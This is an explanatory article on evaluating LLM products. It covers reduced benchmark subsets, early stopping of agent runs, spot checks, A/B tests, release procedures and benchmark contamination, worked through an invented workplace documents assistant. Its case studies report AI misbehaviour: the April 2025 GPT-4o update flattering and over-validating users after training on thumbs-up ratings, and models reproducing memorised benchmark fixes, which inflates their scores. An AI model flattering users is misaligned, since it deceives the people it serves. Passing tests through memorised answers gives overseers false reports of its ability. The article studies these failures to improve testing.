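| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Caching did badly partly because it rounds pass rates. At the loosest setting, it counts a question that passed in 70% of recent runs as a certain pass. It still ranked the runs much better than these errors suggest, presumably because the rounding shifts all scores in a similar way. A worse flaw for regression checks is that if a change makes the application fail a question it has always passed, caching reports another pass without running the question.

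With 100 questions, random sampling had an average error only 0.3 points higher than the fixed subset's. Some elaborate methods did worse than random sampling. When She and Lin grouped questions by their patterns of past results, the average error with 200 questions was at least 2.1 points.

These errors measure the distance from the full benchmark's score, which is itself uncertain. At a pass rate of 80%, a score on 519 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points as an estimate of the pass rate on future questions, and using a subset adds further error. Some runs are also further off than the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 1.4 points means that nearly one run in ten is off by 3 points or more.

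### Why Meta deployed the simpler method

Adaptive testing that measured several abilities was the most accurate method, but the team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions and let developers choose the size. Running the same questions every time lets developers see which ones changed from pass to fail. This is harder with adaptive testing because two versions of an application may get different questions.

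Questions in a fixed subset can also run in parallel, whereas adaptive testing has to wait for each verdict before choosing the next question. If each question takes one minute, 200 questions take 3 hours and 20 minutes in sequence but 10 minutes when run 20 at a time. Adaptive testing might therefore save money on model calls without saving the developers any time.

The figures in the table come from an estimate that combines the fixed subset's results with predictions from the Rasch model, but adding the predictions made little difference. At 200 questions, the combined estimate had an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.43 for the weighted pass rate alone. A team can therefore use the Rasch model once, to choose the questions, and then calculate the weighted pass rate in a spreadsheet.

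Choosing the questions may not take much history either. When She and Lin chose the 200 questions using the 14 runs from a single day, the average error was 1.41 points. They suggest this worked because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. A product in its first month may be less predictable.

With 200 questions, the subset also had a lower average error than random sampling on 299 runs from five other families of agents (1.47 points compared with 1.86). But the results varied between families, and in one with 51 runs, the subset ranked the runs less accurately than random questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.62.

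The documents team has no such history. It can draw five cases at random from each of the 12 topics and use the same 60 cases every time, so that it can compare versions case by case. Meta's results suggest that choosing cases by difficulty would improve the estimate only slightly.

### How far agent tests can shrink

Researchers first developed small subsets for benchmarks with thousands of short questions. According to Hugging Face, the 2024 project tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) cites several other studies in which small subsets gave scores close to those of the full benchmarks or preserved the ranking of models.

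Two recent claims about reducing agent evaluation seem to conflict. Hugging Face says agent benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best, while *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports similar quality at about a hundredth of the cost.

Hugging Face's figure comes from Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, reducing their size by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. A 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified shrank to 21 tasks, which saved about $95 of the typical $163 cost per run.

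*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers attempts to recover the full score, the ranking or the choice of a model from a smaller test. In Ndzomga's results, the selected tasks preserved the ranking of agents well, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 even when the agent programs were new. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable. On Online Mind2Web, some predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

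Random subsets of the same size often ranked agents well, but an unlucky draw could rank them poorly. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on which tasks were drawn.

This study does not establish 3.5 as an upper limit on the reduction factor. Ndzomga chose the 30–70% range partly to remove about half the tasks. At Meta, adaptive testing with 100 of the 519 questions, a fivefold reduction, still had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full results. The size of the original benchmark also limits the factor. Cutting 14,000 questions to 100 is a 140-fold reduction, but the same reduction of an 89-task benchmark would leave less than one task. A team should therefore pay more attention to the number of remaining cases and the size of the error than to the reduction factor.

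PACE avoids the limit by not running the agent. Song and colleagues collected about 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks. Most of these questions cost about a cent each to run, while an agent task costs between $0.38 and $1.89. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 questions on which 13 models' results tracked those models' agent scores, and fitted a formula to predict the agent score from the answers. They then predicted the score of a 14th model that they had left out of the selection, and repeated the process leaving out each model in turn.

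The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and put 84% of pairs of models in the right order. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67 and the predictions got 79% of pairs right. "Similar quality" compares PACE with a random sample of agent tasks that would have comparable errors and cost about a hundred times as much, not with a full run. This cost comparison leaves out running the first models on the 60,000 questions and on the agent benchmarks.

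The selected questions can have little to do with the agent's work. Of the 100 questions that predict SWE-bench Verified, which contains only text and code, 65 involve images. These questions happen to separate strong models from weak ones, but the prediction could be misleading for a new model that is good at coding and poor with images. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used, and recommend updating the set.

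Both claims can therefore be true, because Ndzomga's method runs fewer agent tasks, while PACE replaces them with questions put directly to the model. A product team could use PACE to decide which of ten new models to test properly, but not to test a change to the documents assistant. The questions bypass the assistant's search index, so the score would stay the same even if a new index had left out the whole staff handbook.

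### Stopping a run early

Another way to save money is to run every task but stop each one once its result is fairly certain. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it. Other agents keep trying the same edit and getting the same error, which suggests they will fail.

Their system, EarlyEval, learns such signs from the complete runs of earlier agents. After each step, one small classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure, from features such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. The classifiers take less than a millisecond per step, so they add almost nothing to the cost. To test them on unfamiliar agents, the researchers left each agent out of the training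 data in turn:

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 23% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench, with an unfamiliar model | 25% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, with an unfamiliar agent program | 18% | 2.0 points |

Lower thresholds save more steps but also change the scores more. On SWE-bench Verified, the lowest threshold saved 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points on average. For the table, the researchers used the lowest threshold for each benchmark that kept the average change to about two points. They chose it using the same runs on which they measured the change, so scores for a new agent could change more.

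Success was harder to predict than failure. On TerminalBench with an unfamiliar agent program, only 69% of the runs that the system stopped as successes would have succeeded. On Toolathlon, nearly all the savings came from predicted failures. Stopping predicted failures early could hide an improvement a team has just made. If older versions always failed after repeating an error five times and the new version recovers on the sixth attempt, the classifier may stop it on the fifth. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and complete runs for final scores.

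The method needs many past runs of the same tasks, which most product teams don't have. They can start by limiting the number of steps per run. If the documents agent has never taken more than 12 steps in a successful run, stopping at 15 saves money on runs that are unlikely to succeed. The team should raise the limit when it changes how the agent searches, because a better strategy may take more steps.

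Savings from subsets and early stopping multiply. Running 200 of 519 questions and saving 26% of the steps on those questions would leave about 28% of the original steps, but the errors of both methods would affect the result.

### When subsets mislead

Subsets are worst at catching rare failures. If only one of the 300 cases reveals that the application leaks a colleague's sick leave, a random subset of 60 has a 20% chance of including it. Choosing cases by difficulty can lower that chance, because a privacy test that passes 99% of the time adds almost nothing to an estimate of average ability. Adaptive testing will rarely pick such a test, and Ndzomga's filter always removes it.

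The team should therefore keep must-pass cases separate from the subset and run them on every change. Running ten such cases three times each adds $1.50. Each run should also continue to the end, because stopping early would miss any leak in the final reply.

She and Lin didn't measure how often their subsets miss a regression or lead to a different release decision, and a subset with a low average error could still do either. Suppose a new prompt makes the application fail every question about travel expenses but slightly improves its other answers. The pass rate may barely change on either the subset or the full suite, but the full suite contains 25 questions about travel expenses and the subset only five. Developers are more likely to notice 25 new failures on one topic than five.

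A subset can also become outdated. Ndzomga's 30–70% range depends on which agents have attempted the tasks. A much stronger model may solve nearly all of the selected tasks, and the subset then can't distinguish it from the next strong model. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had the opposite problem. Most of its tasks were too hard, so only four of the 65 were in the range.

Ndzomga estimates that a team needs full runs of five to ten agents before the selection becomes usable and about fifteen before it becomes stable. A team that expects to test only a few versions will spend more on choosing the subset than it saves.

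For the same reason, the documents team should run all 300 cases whenever it replaces the model, the search index or the agent program, even if the weekly run is only two days away. The full run costs $45, less than an hour of the specialist's time. She and Lin likewise recommend choosing the subset again after major changes and running the full benchmark from time to time to measure the subset's error. If 88% of the 60 cases pass but only 79% of the full suite does, the team may have spent weeks adjusting its prompts to those 60 cases and should draw a new set.

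## Spot checks and the decision to release

Even a full run of the test suite checks only for failures the team has thought of, so before a release people should also read some outputs and try the product themselves. The conclusions they can draw from such a spot check, or "vibe check", depend on how they choose the outputs.

### Choosing outputs to read

| How the team chooses | What the sample can show | What it can miss or distort |
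|---|---|---|
| At random | How often the product fails | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Equal numbers from each user group | Whether one group gets worse answers | The overall failure rate, until the team weights the groups by size |
| By complaint | Failures that bothered someone | How common any failure is |
| By disagreement between graders | Errors in a model judge; unclear policies | Failures that every grader overlooks |

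In this invented example, the personnel specialist has time to read 200 of the documents assistant's answers. Contractors ask only 5% of the questions, so a random 200 would include about ten of theirs. The specialist instead reads 50 from each group:

| Group | Share of questions | Failures in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 50% | 2 (4%) |
| Warehouse staff | 30% | 6 (12%) |
| Managers | 15% | 2 (4%) |
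| Contractors | 5% | 15 (30%) |

The contractors' 30% failure rate is now obvious. The sample has 25 failures in 200 answers, or 12.5%, but this overstates the overall rate because contractors make up a quarter of the sample and only 5% of the questions. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the questions gives 0.50 × 4% + 0.30 × 12% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.7%.

A team can also use the answers its graders disagree on to estimate the failure rate, as long as it adds a random sample of the remaining answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes two teams that do something similar. A model judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random share of the others.

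Suppose two judges disagree on 100 of 2,000 answers. A specialist reads all 100 and finds 40 failures, then reads a random 95 of the other 1,900 and finds 2. Each of those 95 answers represents 20, so the estimate is 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 failures, or 4%. Half of those are among answers the judges agreed on. The estimate is rough because the random sample contained only two failures, and the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 9%.

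### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

Complaints are often the quickest way to learn about a new problem. But their number depends on two things that the team doesn't know:

justified complaints = answers × failure rate × share of failures that users report.

If employees ask 8,000 questions in a month and send 40 justified complaints, they may be reporting one failure in ten, which means 400 failures (5% of questions), or one in 50, which means 2,000 failures (25%). You can't tell which is true by reading the complaints more closely. The mix of failure types in the complaints is misleading too, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. Complaints can also double because the team made the feedback button bigger.

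A random sample lets the team estimate the missing failure rate. If the estimate is 5%, employees are reporting about one failure in ten, and the team can use later changes in the number of complaints as a rough warning.

OpenAI's experience shows the use of both individual reports and statistical samples. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as among the first signs of a problem, but they couldn't show how many users it affected. After August, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. By then the company had released a new model that validated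 users less, so this figure doesn't give the rate for the spring.

Privacy rules can prevent a team from reading random conversations. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers at Microsoft described commercial data as "eyes off", meaning that they may not look at it. Some of their teams used a model as a judge to score the conversations and report only the scores. Another team let users see the model's rating of a text and say whether they agreed. Employees ask the documents assistant about illness and pregnancy, so its team might remove names and let only the specialist read the sample. If the team uses a judge instead, it should first validate the judge on conversations that people have agreed to share.

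### What teams do

Most teams check outputs by hand. In the Microsoft study, which combined 26 interviews with a survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing. This figure is a share of respondents, though Van der Maden and colleagues cite it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. Only 182 of the 332 survey responses concerned work with LLMs, and fewer than 3% of the people invited replied.

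Pan and colleagues report that 74% of survey respondents relied on human checking, 52% on model judges and 42% on checks with fixed rules. The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, but only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows that human checking is common but doesn't support the abstract's claim that these teams depend on it primarily. The figure also includes people who approve an agent's actions while it is in use, such as engineers who decide whether to carry out its suggested repair. Such approval protects users but doesn't necessarily show the team whether a new version is better.

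The same researchers conducted 20 detailed case studies, and in 15 of them (75%) the team had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs). These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with expert answers and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some of the 15 had good reasons for not having a set. One team's agent prepares insurance claims, and the team learns of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed. The study ran from April to November 2025 and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so its percentages may not apply to teams today.

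A team can collect evaluation results and still not know how to act on them. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One participant asked what the team would do if its score for groundedness, which is similar to faithfulness, came out at 0.5. The best answer was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

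A tester told another team that its chatbot sounded patronising. The comment was useful, but the team couldn't tell from it whether to change the prompt, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. They also recommend noting each component's most likely failure, how the team would notice it and what the team could adjust. For the documents assistant, the note might be "outdated policy; check the date of the source; remove old files from the index".

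### How far to trust informal checks

Twelve of the 19 practitioners started with vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks are a necessary adaptation to LLMs and should be supported rather than replaced. An LLM product's task often has no single right answer, and people can notice problems that no metric covers. Their reactions can also become criteria. One designer of an educational product listed what made outputs feel good or bad and used the list to evaluate later ones. The developer of a writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters and gave each result a mark in a spreadsheet.

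This is a good argument for using informal checks to find problems, but a weaker one for relying on them to choose which version to release. The interviews record what people say they do, and the study didn't compare releases made with and without such checks. Teams can also keep up a practice because it takes little effort. Vague impressions are also one cause of the results-actionability gap, as the example of the patronising chatbot shows.

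One risk of spot checks is that a small sample can make a product look better or worse than it is. If an assistant fails on 5% of questions, a tester who tries ten has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Someone who sees one striking failure may wrongly conclude that the product is terrible.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had met a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The researchers then simulated such tests on short programming problems. Model judges compared GPT-5.1 with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, from the viewpoint of different users. GPT-5.1's win rates were:

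| Prompts | Beginner | Advanced user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Rewritten without personalisation | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten to suit the user | 77% | 58% |

With the original prompts, changing only the simulated user reversed the result. Changing the prompts to suit a beginner reversed it again. Real people may react less extremely than model judges playing a role, but a team of programmers should still be wary of deciding on its own whether warehouse staff will like an assistant.

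People also tend to see what they expect. A developer who has just rewritten a prompt will probably try the questions the change was meant to fix and judge the answers generously. The team can reduce this bias by showing testers the old and new answers side by side, in random order and without version labels. The testers should include someone from each group of employees, use their own questions as well as a shared list, and write down their verdicts before discussing them. Reading 50 pairs at four minutes each takes a little over three hours.

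### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its expert testers felt uneasy about it. Engineers had made many candidate versions and selected a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known internally as HH then did best in an A/B test, in which users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day.

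The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a discussion channel about sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of being honest with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

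OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the users' positive response. It began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

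In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A direct test for sycophancy was the obvious missing check. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that a developer, Tim Duffy, had published another by the time of its article. A simple version presents the same weak business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checks whether the model is kinder to the user. With 200 plans, two framings and two versions of the model, this takes 800 replies. At the prices invented for the documents assistant, $0.05 per run and $0.01 per verdict, it would cost $48.

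It is less certain that such a test would have stopped the release. Adler also asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The previous version was sycophantic too, as Altman later admitted, so a comparison could have made the increase look tolerable. OpenAI needed a fixed limit on sycophancy as well as a comparison. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, which a test of single questions with memory switched off would miss.

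The testers had already done their spot checks, and their unease was known before the release. Taking it seriously would have meant delaying the launch, perhaps by a few days, to collect examples and write the test. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

One correct warning doesn't prove that testers are reliable. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica doubts that experts' impressions of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about the actual risk. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A rule that lets any tester block a release would stop every update if such false alarms always occurred, but would block few good updates if they were rare.

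### What ratings and A/B tests miss

Since people can be satisfied with wrong answers, ratings can favour the worse version. Suppose two versions of the documents assistant each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 850 | 850 |
| "I found nothing" | 100 | 20 |
| Confident wrong answers | 50 | 130 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 89% |

In this invented example, employees can't tell a confident wrong answer from a correct one, so they approve of 90% of both, but they approve of only 30% of replies saying that nothing was found. Version B wins the A/B test even though it gives more than twice as many wrong answers as version A. Adding more users to the test would only make the team more certain, mistakenly, that B is better.

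Teams also receive few ratings. Nahar and colleagues report very low response rates at Microsoft, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't. A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study made this complaint about legal research, where an answer can be wrong in several specific ways. Another said users were delighted when a voice assistant did something the developers considered a bug.

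Training a model on ratings also risks rewarding whatever pleases people. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky. OpenAI still finds these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Measures of user behaviour have similar problems. Microsoft teams track whether people notice a feature, try it and keep the text it produces. Keeping the text is better evidence of usefulness than a click, but people may keep a mistake they haven't noticed. The number of people who return each day can rise because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters them.

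A/B tests are still the best way to measure how a change affects what people do, because they assign users to versions at random. The team should choose an outcome close to the product's purpose. For the documents assistant, this could be how many employees contact the personnel department within a week about the same question they asked the assistant. The specialist should also grade a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced them. With 200 answers from each version, a rise in wrong answers from 5% to 13% would almost certainly be visible, regardless of the thumbs ratings.

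### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code got past the company's checks for different reasons.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results on most tasks, but much faster ones, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. More test cases wouldn't have helped, because they couldn't show what loss of quality users would accept. Offering the new default to a small group for a week and asking them about it would have cost very little. Counting the users who switched back to high effort would have been misleading, because most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more prominent.

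The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made earlier edits. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

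An automatic test could have moved the clock forward by an hour, sent three more messages, and checked that the model still had its reasoning from the first message when it answered the third. Two messages might not have been enough, because the bug spared the most recent block of reasoning. The test would have cost a few cents to run and taken perhaps an hour or two to write, but somebody would have had to think of it. Anthropic later tried a more general check, giving the faulty code and the related code to its Code Review tool. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 came out only in April, after the bug had reached users.

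The third change was the instruction to be less wordy, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no loss of quality, and released it on 16 April. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

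Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for this drop. When a company runs many evaluations, one score can easily fall by chance, but a similar fall on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The broader suite could have caught the problem before the release. If the drop was three percentage points, detecting it reliably might take about 870 tasks with each version of the prompt. Leading models cost $1.40 to $1.90 per task on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, so the test would cost roughly $2,500 to $3,300, which is a lot for the documents team but very little for a company with a widely used coding product.

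Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that could reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the public version. Wider staff use might not have exposed the second fault, because a change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

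### When a small rollout looks healthy

In a gradual rollout, or canary release, a few users get the new version first, and the team extends it to more people if nothing goes wrong. All the teams interviewed in the Microsoft study work this way, while only 36.7% of survey respondents had adopted A/B tests. A canary release limits the damage from a fault only if the team notices the fault before extending the release.

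Anthropic was using canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks in August 2025, when three server faults reached users. One, a routing error, began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, the overall pass rate would have fallen by 0.16 points (0.008 × 20), which no ordinary test suite would detect. When the error reached 16% of requests at the end of the month, the fall would have been 3.2 points.

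Testing each type of server separately makes the same fault much easier to find. If the pass rate is 80% on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones, about 80 test requests to each type will reliably detect the difference. At the documents assistant's prices, the 160 requests would cost about $10. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which can reveal faults that appear only after a release. In this case, a routine change on 29 August to the distribution of requests had made the original error much worse.

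Averages over requests can also hide how many people are affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too. The team should therefore count affected users as well as failed requests.

A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Code can check every reply for unexpected characters at almost no cost, and Anthropic later added such tests to its release process. The third fault, in software that prepares the model's calculations for the chips, sometimes discarded the most probable next token. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so a few successful spot checks could easily have missed it. Anthropic also notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helps users but can cause tests that check only the final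 result to miss a fault.

### A release procedure

The documents team can turn these lessons into a one-page procedure. Before seeing any results, the team writes down which tests block a release, how large a drop it will accept on the other tests and who makes the final decision. For example, a reply that reveals a colleague's sick leave always blocks the release, while the share of correct answers may fall by at most two percentage points, and only if the new version is at least twice as fast. The team should also write down what it will do when a limit is exceeded, so that a bad score leads to action and not just further monitoring.

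Some of the test cases should stay hidden from the people who write the prompts. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes certain tests, the model it releases is bound to pass them, as *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues about the training of Claude 4. The team could reserve 100 cases for releases and replace any that developers have seen.

Next, the testers read the 50 pairs of answers and try the product. The team agrees in advance on how to handle a conflict between their judgement and the scores:

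| Scores | Testers | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| All within the limits | No objections | Starts the gradual rollout |
| All within the limits | At least one objection | Spends up to two days collecting examples and writing 20 to 50 test cases for the problem |
| A blocking test fails | Any view | Stops the release |
| Another score is below its limit | Prefer the new version | Reads the failed cases, and continues only if the tests were wrong |

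If the new cases confirm an objection, the team fixes the problem before the release. If they don't, it can start the rollout and watch for the problem. If nobody can turn the unease into a test within two days, the person responsible has to decide, and should wait if the suspected fault could cause serious harm. The team should record every objection and whether it proved right. After 20 releases, it will have some evidence of how far to trust its testers' impressions.

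The rollout might start with 5% of employees, then go to 25% and finally to everyone. With 400 questions on a working day, the first group asks about 20 a day, or 100 in a week. If a particular type of failure appears in none of those 100 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. For a product this small, the first stage mostly limits how many people see a fault. Each stage should last long enough to include different kinds of use, such as employees returning to an old conversation or claiming expenses at the end of the month.

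During the rollout, the team runs its code checks on every reply, has the specialist read a random sample from both versions and reads every complaint. It decides in advance what triggers a return to the old version, such as one leak of private information or five more wrong answers per 100 than before. Releasing one change at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. When several changes must be released together, the team should test the combination and then remove the changes one by one, as Anthropic did with its prompt.

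A rollback works only if the old prompt, model and search index are still available, so the team should try rolling back once before it has to. The old version may also have faults. OpenAI returned to a version of GPT-4o that was too flattering, partly because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the documents team restores last month's index, it may bring back a handbook that the company has since replaced. The team should therefore run the blocking tests on the old version too, using the current policies.

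## What public benchmark scores can and cannot decide

A team usually looks at public benchmark scores when it chooses a model to build on, before it has any tests of its own. Suppose the documents team is considering two models, and one scores three points higher on a well-known reasoning benchmark. That difference may have nothing to do with how well either model would answer questions about parental leave.

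### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the concept to LLM benchmarks by separating the ability from the task and the scoring rule. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct number.

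A model can reason soundly and still fail a GSM8K problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic error. It can also answer correctly because the problem was in its training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but a less clearly valid measure of logical reasoning.

They reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how often such problems arise. Starting from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they used keywords and a small model to narrow the list to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. These are some of the results:

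| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. For example, people understand "harmlessness" in different ways. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and everything after 2024.

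The source of a benchmark's questions can also limit what its score means. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the numbers are easy to work with. A high score on these problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The documents assistant would have a similar problem with a question-answering benchmark in which every question has an answer. A model could rank first on it and still invent a benefit when the company's documents don't mention one.

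### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model saw a benchmark's questions or answers during training. It can raise the score without making the model better at new tasks. If 10% of the tasks have leaked, and the model solves all of these instead of the 60% it would otherwise have solved, the score rises by 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percentage points.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination as well as the faulty tests. It began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

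OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, tests and original fix, and GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. Model judges rated how much each reply revealed and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 described the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a code comment from another task. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

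These examples show that models from three companies had been trained on some of the tasks. They don't show how much the scores rose as a result, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized. Contamination may have raised the scores of two models by different amounts even if those scores are the same, so it can also distort a ranking.

The documents team's handbook is private, so a model can't have memorised it unless someone published it. A model that did well on a public benchmark partly by remembering the answers would not have that advantage on questions about the handbook.

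### When a benchmark has little room left

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely distinguish them. SWE-Bench Pro became saturated within eight months, as its best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A team that used it to choose a model at the start of that period would have needed a different benchmark within a year.

The maximum may also be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. In the review of SWE-Bench Pro that used coding agents, OpenAI judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. The best model scored 80.3%, but only 72.6% of the tasks were not judged broken, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests that accept incomplete solutions were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks, so on at least 3.6% the model passed despite some other fault, such as a test for something the prompt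 never mentioned. It may have guessed well or remembered the original code, since OpenAI found some contamination in this benchmark too. Further gains at this level could come from better guessing or better memory of the original projects.

Slow progress is just as hard to interpret. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Without checking the tasks, nobody could tell whether the models had stopped improving or had solved most of the solvable tasks.

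### The same model through an API and in a chatbot

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, but most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether API results carry over to chatbots. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models in the providers' APIs.

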